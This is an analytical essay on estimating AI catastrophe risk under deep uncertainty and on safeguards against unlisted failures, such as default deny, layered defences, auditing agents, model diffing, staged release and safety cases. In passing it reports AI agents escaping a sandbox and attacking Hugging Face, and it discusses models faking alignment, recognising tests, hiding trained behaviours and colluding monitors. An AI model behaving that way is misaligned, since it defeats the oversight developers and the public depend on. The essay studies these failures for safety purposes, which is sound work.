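Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea how something will go, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Few people would conclude that it was harmless just because nobody knew what it would do.

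Alexander then considers several arguments that ignorance justifies calm, and finds that none works. No record exists for alien starships, or for AI above human level, so we can't assume that AI won't kill everyone just because things that could do so are rare. Nor does extinction have a 1 per cent chance just because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, long dead, or hoping to buy uranium, but thinking up another hundred stories would not halve the danger. A lack of proof doesn't make the chance zero either. Early in the coronavirus outbreak, he says, doctors told people to relax because there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

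These replies are sound, but Cowen's case for going ahead with AI doesn't rest only on the fallacy. He thinks the safe and technologically quiet decades that most Americans have known are ending anyway. Since nobody can choose to keep things as they are, he would rather get the benefits of AI along with the upheaval. He also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

The weak point in Cowen's argument is how unlikely he takes extinction to be. He calls it a "distant possibility", which Alexander complains could mean 1 per cent or 33 per cent, Alexander's own estimate. A gamble that makes sense at 1 per cent may not make sense at 33 per cent. The risk can also be high even if every specific scenario is unlikely. If there were a thousand equally likely stories about the future, each would have a 0.1 per cent chance, but if 330 of them ended in extinction, the risk would still be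 33 per cent.

Alexander's own rule is that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, you should give it a 50 per cent chance. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", which uses invented words. Any other figure, he says, needs a specific argument. But the rule has the same problem as counting the aliens' plans.

### How the outcomes are divided

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses the principle of indifference, under which you give possibilities equal probabilities when you have no more reason to believe one than another. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. The book is either red or not red, which suggests a 50 per cent probability of red. But if you list ten colours, red gets 10 per cent. And if you reason about blue and green as you first did about red, the probabilities of the three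 colours add up to 150 per cent.

The same thing happens with predictions about AI. If the outcomes are "good" and "bad", equal weights give a 50 per cent chance of a bad one. Dividing the bad outcome into three kinds raises that chance to 75 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The table applies equal weights to these and three other ways of dividing the outcomes.

| Outcomes that get equal weight | Chance of a bad outcome |
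|---|---|
| One good, one bad | 50% |
| One good, three bad | 75% |
| Three good, one bad | 25% |
| One good, plus the 35 entries on Dai and Kokotajlo's list | 97% |
| Four ways to survive, one catastrophe | 20% |

This undermines the argument that most possible outcomes are bad, so ignorance favours disaster. People who make the argument usually mean that only a tiny share of the goals a powerful system could have would leave room for people, not just that their list of bad outcomes is longer. But that claim requires a way of measuring shares of all possible goals, and there may be several.

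Even a simple quantity can cause this problem. Suppose a car took between one and two minutes to drive a mile, and you know nothing else. If every time in that range is equally likely, there is a 50 per cent chance that it took less than a minute and a half, and so averaged more than 40 miles an hour. But you could also say that its speed was between 30 and 60 miles an hour. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance that it averaged more than 40 is 67 per cent.

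Greaves thinks the principle of indifference holds in some restricted form that nobody yet knows how to state. It gives the right answer for a coin you know nothing about, and doctors rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials.

Equal weights are easiest to defend when you know something about the process that produces the outcome. Most poker hands are weak, and a player who hasn't looked at her cards is right to expect a weak hand, because shuffling makes every hand equally likely. She would have no such reason if the dealer were choosing the cards. Developers train an AI system on examples and discard versions that misbehave, so its goal isn't drawn at random, though training may still settle on a stand-in for the goal they wanted. The pessimist therefore has to argue that training rarely finds the goals people want, as Yudkowsky does when he compares it with natural selection.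 That claim about training may be true, but ignorance doesn't support it.

### Whether unforeseen harms and benefits cancel out

Greaves uses a much smaller decision to test the idea that, if ignorance favours neither side, unforeseen harms and benefits cancel out and can be left out of the estimate. Somebody stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child some of them conceive that day. Everything those children and their descendants do is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

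These effects don't fade with time, and they almost certainly don't cancel out. Suppose that each unforeseen effect has an even chance of adding or subtracting one unit of good. After a hundred effects, the total will be about 8 units from zero on average, and after ten thousand it will be about 80. The effects may easily outweigh the good of helping one person across a road.

Someone deciding whether to help an old lady can ignore the unforeseen effects of helping her. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is a matching story in which not helping her does. The two stories are equally plausible, so the unforeseen effects make no difference to the expected value of helping, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

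In what she calls complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think the unforeseen effects would tend to favour one choice, reasons to think they would tend to favour the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives also affects population size, which has large consequences, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing requires you to treat them as equally strong.

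The unlisted part of AI risk is a case of complex cluelessness. People have specific reasons to expect bad surprises (training can reward cheating that nobody foresaw) and specific reasons to expect solutions (people are looking for them), but these reasons aren't symmetrical. For instance, a story in which a capable system hides bad intentions is much more plausible than one in which it hides good ones.

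Anyone who assumes that the surprises cancel is therefore making a definite claim about them. In the earlier example of ten listed failures, the assumption meant that an unforeseen solution had a 23 per cent chance of arriving in time. Ignorance alone is no reason to choose that figure over 10 or 40 per cent.

A forecaster can represent this with a range of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise credences. Suppose the forecaster thinks that the risk from unlisted failures and the chance of an unlisted solution could each be anywhere from 5 to 40 per cent. With the same ten listed failures, the total risk is then between 26 and 61 per cent. That range includes the 40.1 per cent from the list alone, so the forecaster can't say whether that figure is too high or too low.

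Whether this matters depends on the decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 20 per cent, it is worth taking on every figure in the range. If it is worth taking only above 45 per cent, it is worth taking on some figures but not others. Greaves describes different rules for such cases. A liberal rule allows any choice unless some alternative is better on every figure, so the forecaster could either take the precaution or skip it. A stricter rule forbids a choice if an alternative is better on any figure, so it would forbid both. Greaves also leaves open the possibility that there is no special problem here and that a rational person should simply settle on one number.

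Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, have taken the worry further. In 2025 they debated an argument that people who care equally about everyone, however distant in space and time, have no reason to prefer any action to any other. Such people would have to compare whole futures, but they can picture most of them only vaguely and have never thought of many others. For example, work to prevent an AI takeover might make companies complacent or speed up the development of dangerous systems. According to the argument, it is arbitrary to assume that the effects nobody has considered cancel out, because discovering one new harm should change your opinion of the harms you haven't discovered, and nobody knows by how much.

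One reply to the argument is that if no alternative is better, you may as well do whatever seemed best before. Defenders answer that the argument casts doubt on your reasons for thinking it best. The argument is strongest when applied to the value of the whole future, and its defenders accept that people can sensibly choose a present or treat a headache. An estimate of AI risk concerns a narrower question, whether a catastrophe will happen. The defenders think superhuman AI would be so unfamiliar that even near-term predictions about its arrival are suspect, which supports a wide range for the risk. But a wide range can still be useful, as the 20 per cent precaution shows.

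### How beliefs change when somebody thinks of something new

Bayes' rule only reweights possibilities that you have already considered, so it has nothing to say about one that occurs to you for the first time. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, use the example of Columbus, who presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or sink, but could not have considered discovering a new continent. They propose that probability for the new possibility should come proportionally from all the old ones. If A and B are old possibilities that can't both be true, P is your probability before the discovery and P⁺ is your probability after it, then

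**P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)**

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that AI goes well, a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe because a system learns a stand-in goal, and a 10 per cent chance of one because its makers specify the wrong goal. She then thinks of a new kind of catastrophe and gives it 20 per cent. She reduces each of the old figures by a fifth, to 48, 24 and 8 per cent. A good outcome is still twice as likely as a catastrophe from a stand-in goal, but the total risk has risen from 40 to 52 per cent. If she had instead thought of a new way for AI to go well and given it 20 per cent, the risk would have fallen to 32 per cent.

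The rule doesn't tell her how much probability to give the new possibility, or whether to expect good or bad ones. She may still want to allow for discoveries before she makes them, and Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to learn things they can't now imagine. Suppose she expects to discover a possibility that will take 20 per cent of her probability, and thinks it equally likely to be good or bad. Her present estimate of 40 per cent would rise to 52 if it were bad and fall to 32 if it were good, which averages 42. The same calculation would raise an estimate of 1 per cent to about 11 and lower one of 90 per cent to 82. In general, expecting evenly balanced discoveries raises estimates below 50 per cent and lowers those above it. But "evenly balanced" is again an assumption about how to divide the outcomes, and if she thought the discovery had a 40 per cent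 chance of being bad, her estimate would stay at 40 per cent.

She has some evidence about how large an allowance to make. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson note in their book *Beyond Uncertainty* that people apparently learn in which situations surprises are more likely. New classes of attack have kept appearing in computer security for decades, and AI researchers were surprised several times in 2025. This is a good reason to make a larger allowance than one would in plumbing, for example, but it doesn't settle how much of the allowance should be for catastrophes.

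Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two ways in which people become aware of more possibilities. Suppose you don't know whether tonight's film is in French or German, or whether it is a thriller or a comedy. You expand your possibilities if you realise that it could be a drama, and you refine them if you realise that the film's language could be easy or difficult to follow. If you thought German twice as likely as French, then under the rule you should still think so after either realisation. That seems reasonable here, because neither realisation gives you evidence about which language the film is in.

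They accept the rule for the limited cases its advocates had in mind, but deny that rationality always requires it. A new idea can change how you understand your old ones, so there may be no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't.

Suppose an engineer thinks a system is equally likely to have learned the intended goal or a stand-in for it. A system with the intended goal would certainly pass her tests, and one with a stand-in would have a 25 per cent chance. When the system passes, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the intended goal. Then it occurs to her for the first time that a system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. She now thinks that a system with a stand-in would have had a 75 per cent chance of passing, so the odds fall to 4 to 3. She has seen no new results, but the old ones are weaker evidence than she thought. Reverse Bayesianism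 would have kept the odds at 4 to 1.

Other philosophers disagree about whether anyone can repair the rule. Anna Mahtani argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction on the rule gives the right results. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes that people first work out how the new idea changes the set of possibilities and only then assign probabilities. The engineer would then have to reconsider what her tests meant before she assigned any probabilities. That seems right for alignment, where a new failure mode is often also a reason to distrust the evidence that a system is safe.

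### Whether the argument proves too much

If the possibility of unforeseen dangers were enough to condemn AI, it would condemn any new technology. Cowen imagines someone objecting to fire because it could burn everything and kill everyone, and says it was good overall that people went ahead. Nobody could have listed everything that printing would lead to, yet he thinks anyone redoing world history would keep the printing press.

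Attempts to make AI safer also carry unknown dangers. Karni and Vierø describe how French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Nobody yet knew that mosquitoes carry yellow fever, and the bowls gave them somewhere to breed. A ban on AI research could likewise cause harm that nobody foresees. Cowen warns that delay could give China the lead, and that AI might help with other threats to humanity's existence. In an interview he linked to in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also argued that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

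Not knowing every way a system can fail doesn't by itself show that it could cause a catastrophe. Nobody has listed every way a bicycle can fail, but we can be confident that none of the missing ones would kill everyone, because we know roughly how much harm a bicycle can do. To argue that unlisted AI failures add to the risk of catastrophe, you need a reason to think that an AI could do that much harm.

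Alexander shows how an estimate of the risk can depend on which historical record is used. An optimist can say that there have been about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture and none of them killed humanity, so the risk from a new one is about zero. Alexander answers that a sapient species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*, and the successor has wiped out its predecessor each time, so the risk is about 100 per cent. He doesn't claim that the second record is the right one, only that people can choose whichever record suits them and that they need an argument for their choice.

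His record is also weaker evidence than the record of inventions. A species that gradually evolves into another hasn't obviously been wiped out by it, and no earlier human species designed its successor or trained it to be friendly. But the comparison does capture how AI would differ from fire and printing, because AI could become more intelligent than the people using it. Such a system could search for gaps in its makers' precautions, as Yudkowsky fears, whereas the mosquitoes in Panama weren't looking for a way into the hospital. The Americans also had time to learn how yellow fever spread and eradicate it, but people might not get a second chance with AI.

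With this premise, the argument no longer applies to every technology. But it is then only as strong as the premise, so someone who thinks AI will remain an ordinary tool has little reason to worry about unlisted catastrophes.

The premise matters less to the worry about measures against AI. A government could usually lift a research ban that did harm, since the ban could not act to prevent it. But Cowen thinks waiting has its own risks. He expects upheaval with or without AI, and a country that held back might have to live through it without AI's benefits.

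## Protecting against failures nobody has listed

Several precautions, such as cutting an AI system off from the internet, work without a complete list of failures, but each has drawbacks and stops working under some conditions.

### Allowing only what somebody has approved

Marcus Ranum, who wrote an early firewall, argues in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005) that listing dangers is a poor way to keep them out. In the early days of the internet, network managers turned off a few risky services and let all other traffic through. This was workable while there were about 15 well-known ways to break into a network. By 2005 a typical antivirus program recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and some analysts counted 200 to 700 new threats a month. Ranum calls the effort to keep up with them "enumerating badness". He wanted to run only about 30 programs, so it would have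 been much less work to list those and block everything else, a rule known as default deny.

Ranum once used the rule on a bank's website. The bank wanted to recognise attacks and divert them, but he persuaded it to divert every request that didn't match a complete list of correctly formed addresses. Even a worm that exploited an undiscovered flaw would then fail, unless its request matched the list.

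Managers often told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program in use. He thought this was a confession of incompetence. Quest was more sympathetic in *Hacking* (2005), a reply to Ranum on a security mailing list. He agreed that approved lists are far more effective where they work, but thought they work only for people who know a system closely. He described a company whose main program was understood in detail only by a couple of developers who had left long ago. The company installs a default-deny product, many things break, and it gives up after repeated attempts to fix them. Ranum replied that he had never claimed default deny would work for a service provider, which protects systems that other people run.

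Yudkowsky proposes a similar rule for AI in his dialogue on security mindset, published by MIRI. The system would use only methods its operators had approved, so if it discovered a new ability, it would wait for approval before using it. Letting it proceed until an operator says no works only if the operator is watching and can react in time. Waiting for approval protects people against any failure that involves an unapproved method, including failures nobody has imagined.

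The rule makes an AI less useful, because people want capable systems partly for the methods they wouldn't have thought of themselves. If an agent needs 500 steps for a job, one step in twenty requires a new approval, and each approval takes ten minutes, the approvals take more than four hours. An operator who has to answer 25 requests per job will probably also stop reading them carefully.

It is also hard to say what an approval covers. Permission to send email includes permission to email a colleague and ask for their password. Approving each step doesn't solve this, because harmless steps can combine into a harmful plan. Thirty approved actions allow about 590 trillion sequences of ten, too many to check. Ranum's 30 programs each did a fairly narrow job, whereas an agent that is allowed to write and run code can do almost anything a computer can. Yudkowsky's version is harder still because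 it applies to methods of thinking, and nobody can yet reliably tell which methods a neural network is using.

Default deny is therefore easiest to apply to what a system can reach, such as network connections, files and accounts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes training models without live internet access and accepts that this slows releases. But the software that enforces such a rule can have flaws. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that got access to a public chatbot during a training task.

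### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers use several barriers in case one fails, an approach known as defence in depth. OpenAI uses four kinds: alignment training, sandboxes (isolated environments in which a model runs), safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. One barrier may stop a failure that the designers of the others never thought of. This helps less if the barriers fail under the same conditions.

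Suppose three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. If whatever defeats one also defeats the others, they fail together 10 per cent of the time, and two of the three add no protection.

Most real cases are probably in between, with some chance of a condition that defeats every safeguard. The table assumes that each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, and that failures from other causes are independent.

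| Chance of a condition that defeats every safeguard | Three safeguards all fail | Ten safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 2% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 1 per cent chance of a shared weakness makes three safeguards about ten times as likely to fail together as if they were independent. In the third row, adding a fourth similar safeguard lowers the risk that they all fail from 2.05 to 2.00 per cent, while adding one that fails half the time for unrelated reasons lowers it to 1.03 per cent.

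Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, recommend that researchers often prefer a less reliable alignment technique if it fails for different reasons from the others. They considered which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques. They relied on argument rather than experiment, and they call the results highly uncertain.

Three of the techniques are cheap to add to today's language models. In the first, people reward the answers they prefer. In the second, an AI does the judging, following written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. Dung and Mai conclude that five conditions could defeat all three:

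- the system's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- it learns early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- something in its training produces emergent misalignment;
- judging its work turns out to be hardly easier than doing it;
- it behaves well in training but generalises badly to new situations.

The overlap is unsurprising, because all three techniques adjust a language model after its main training in much the same way. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, which might expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns behind a behaviour, which might suppress emergent misalignment. Bad generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both, but nobody knows whether they can be combined in practice.

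Only one of the seven techniques, Scientist AI, seems to avoid bad generalisation. It is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals. It would probably be much less capable than competing systems for the foreseeable future, so companies would be tempted to build something else.

Dung and Mai say their seven conditions aren't a complete list. If they had made their table in January 2025, they would probably have left out emergent misalignment, which they think could defeat four of the seven techniques. This is only one case, but it suggests that an unlisted failure may defeat several similar safeguards at once. If so, calculations based only on the listed conditions will make the safeguards look more independent than they are.

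Yudkowsky is wary of relying on many layers for the same reason he rejects the seven hidden keys. He wants one main defence that should simply work, with others as fallbacks, provided they don't make the system harder to understand. Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique could be reliable enough against a catastrophe. These positions are compatible in principle, but nobody has yet built the main defence for AI.

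When AIs monitor other AIs, their failures may again not be independent. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that current misalignment is "bounded", meaning that a model may cheat at its task or be overeager, but it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, a monitor with different instructions won't side with the model it watches, and extra monitors raise the chance of catching a failure. If the models all shared a hidden goal, extra monitors would add nothing. The paper doesn't rule out such a shared goal in more capable systems.

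### Looking for failures without a list

Developers can also search for unlisted failures. Ranum did something like this in 1994, when he was writing software to alert a firewall's administrator to trouble. His first version searched the system's logs for known signs of trouble. The second discarded every entry he knew to be uninteresting and reported the rest. It found faults he says he would never have thought to look for.

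One approach for AI is to have another AI search for failures. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that researchers built auditing agents to find deception and hidden goals, and used them on Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025. Petri, another tool from 2025, holds long conversations with a model to test for kinds of misalignment that researchers have specified.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how well such a search works. They trained each of 56 versions of an open language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to users from Anthropic. An auditing agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could use only ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5 per cent of investigations.

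The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. But success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. The hardest models to audit learned from example conversations, and their training explicitly penalised confessions. Success on these averaged 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

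Giving the agent summaries of Petri's conversations lowered its success rate to 30.9 per cent. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. These agents were a little like the students who overlooked the missing branches of the fault tree, since a list of dramatic failures drew their attention away from the rest. The summaries did help with some behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong.

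The agents also had trouble interpreting good evidence. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to think of the right hypothesis.

Real audits may be harder than this experiment, because the auditor knew there was a hidden behaviour to find, and researchers had planted it by narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that arises by itself. But the auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. People had also thought of all 14 behaviours, so the experiment tests whether an auditor can find a failure without being told what it is, but not whether it could recognise one that nobody has a concept for.

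Comparing a new model with an older one is closer to Ranum's second version. People ignore what the two models have in common and examine the differences. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. Small shifts can reveal a hidden training objective, even on text unrelated to that objective.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of models from different families. They trained another network to describe two models using one set of features, part of which was reserved for features found in only one of the models. They then strengthened or suppressed some of these features to see how the model's behaviour changed. In an open model from OpenAI, they found a feature that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. When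 they strengthened this feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright.

Jiralerspong and Bricken hadn't known about this mechanism, and they present it as an example of finding unknown unknowns. OpenAI presumably knew that it had trained the model to refuse such requests, so the discovery was probably not new to everybody. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that most of the flagged features don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and that the procedure sometimes missed features on a repeat run that it had found before. They recommend using the procedure for screening, with further tests to confirm each finding.

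*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that the simpler method of asking a language model to compare two models' answers worked about as well as a method based on internal features. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a similar comparison for agents. It summarises each action, groups similar actions together, and highlights those that one model takes much more often than other models do. People then judge which of these are misbehaviour, because many only reflect a different strategy.

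Comparing two models can't reveal a fault that both share. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will miss a fault that grows slowly, because every step looks small. Both models may also behave well on the chosen prompts and differ only in situations that nobody tried.

Some researchers think the best way to work on unknown unknowns is to study the worst known failures. One argued this in an online discussion of deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. He agreed that unknown unknowns are in a sense the biggest problem in AI safety, but said research goes badly without a concrete failure to work on. He also expected the missing failures to be mostly variations on the worst known ones. If things go badly, he thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that deceptive alignment, broadly defined, would in hindsight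 be among the causes.

Another participant agreed that concrete cases were needed but wanted at least three, as different as possible. He had found when writing software libraries that one designed for a few similar uses worked badly for any other. Sheshadri and colleagues' results support his view. Their best tool found the hidden behaviour more than 80 per cent of the time in models that had learned it from documents, but hardly helped with the hardest models. Anyone who had tested it only on the first kind would have thought the problem nearly solved.

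### Releasing systems in stages

Developers can also learn about unlisted failures by expanding a system's use in small steps and watching what happens. If the system misbehaves in one conversation in a million, a trial with 10,000 conversations has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing this. A release that leads to ten million conversations is almost certain to reveal it, but the system will have misbehaved in about ten of them. That does little harm if the misbehaviour is a rude answer, but if it is an attempt to disable the company's safeguards, even one success may be unacceptable.

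Staged release works only for failures that people notice and survive. It also assumes that a system's behaviour at one stage predicts its behaviour at the next, but a system that was waiting until it could kill its programmers, as Yudkowsky fears, would pass every earlier stage.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* nevertheless defends releasing advanced models to the public. Its author accepts that internal use gives attackers fewer ways in, but thinks it lets more failures go unnoticed because fewer outsiders are watching. He also thinks that monitoring throughout training could catch a tendency to scheme before a model is good at hiding it. That seems right if the tendency appears well before the skill, but nobody knows whether it will.

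The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before any release, so the stages have to begin earlier. OpenAI now distinguishes research, internal use and external use, with a safety review between stages. During research it keeps models in sandboxes, and during internal use it tests their alignment and monitors them closely.

In late 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set threshold, and that the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. The proposal applies default deny to ability, so it would guard against some failures that nobody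 has listed.

Enforcing such a limit requires measuring a model's ability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

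A company that is cautious on its own puts itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it lost competitive ground when it suspended work on its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories had similar standards. Its monitoring also uses computing power that could otherwise train or run models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts this overhead at about 20 per cent.

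### What policies and laws ask about unlisted risks

In its original safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI named several categories of risk to track and promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new ones, which it called "unknown unknowns". Seeking them out was one of the framework's five main elements.

OpenAI changed its approach in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, which concentrates on three tracked categories of dangerous ability. A second group, the research categories, covers less well understood worries. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), these include whether a model can conceal its abilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent people from shutting it down.

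The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria an ability must meet before OpenAI treats it as relevant: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A danger nobody has thought of can't meet the first two, because nobody can judge whether it is plausible or measure it. The framework's research categories don't fill this gap, since they include only dangers that have already been named.

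Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticises the change in how *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* treats unknown unknowns. He thinks the original approach was meant to treat them as a threat before anybody had identified them, whereas the new one is to revise the framework once they become known. Revision is a common approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies may update their policies as they understand the risks better. Revising a policy after the first failure is reasonable if that failure is small, but it is no use if the failure is irreversible.

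The events of 2026 support Mowshowitz only in part. Evading safeguards was already a research category when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the framework had a name for the behaviour. But OpenAI was revising the framework the following month, which is the sequence he described. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports new monitoring that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring would help with an unlisted failure only if the activity looked worrying.

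In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's new law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The framework applies to models that OpenAI releases, and in some cases to internal ones that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

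The AI Act itself defines a systemic risk largely by the scale of its effects, such as harm to public health or safety that can spread widely, so the definition covers a catastrophe caused by any mechanism, including an unlisted one. But the Act refers to effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a danger that no reasonable developer could have foreseen may fall outside it until the harm has happened. The size of this gap depends on what regulators expect a developer to foresee. For example, a developer who had read the published lists of alignment failures could hardly claim that deception was unforeseeable.

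### Safety cases and the claim that the list is complete

Regulators and operators in some dangerous industries rely on safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. With a list of tests, a developer may go ahead if no test finds a problem, but a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer to show that the system is safe enough.

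A safety case usually includes a claim that the developers have identified the important hazards. Nobody can prove that claim, but the developers can support it by describing how they searched, who took part, and how often the latest audits still found new kinds of misbehaviour. They can also rely on it as little as possible, for example by arguing that the system will do no harm because it can't reach anything valuable, which doesn't require a list of its possible motives. If they argue instead that the system will do no harm because it passed tests for deception, sabotage and cheating, they have to assume that no other kind of misbehaviour matters.

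OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. This implies that a list of hazards drawn up for one model may be out of date for the next.

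The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposed safeguards that depend to different degrees on a list of known failures. The alignment safeguards would have developers clean up training data, penalise models that exploit their test environments, and track whether models recognise tests. These all address failures that somebody has already named. The monitoring safeguard is a live system that would look for misaligned actions, alert a member of staff and automatically pause the run. It can catch a familiar kind of misbehaviour with an unforeseen cause, as in several of the surprises of 2025, but it still needs some criterion for what counts as misaligned.

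Containment is the safeguard that depends least on a list of failures, but developers may have overlooked a hole in the sandbox. OpenAI therefore suggests using versions of the model from the same training run to attack the sandbox and the services reachable from it, after checking that this is safe. It also suggests recording agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure that the monitors missed.

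These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. When a company releases a model, it has to let the model read users' files, run code or use the internet, so the company can no longer argue that the model can't reach anything valuable. It then has to rely much more on the claim that its tests covered everything that matters.
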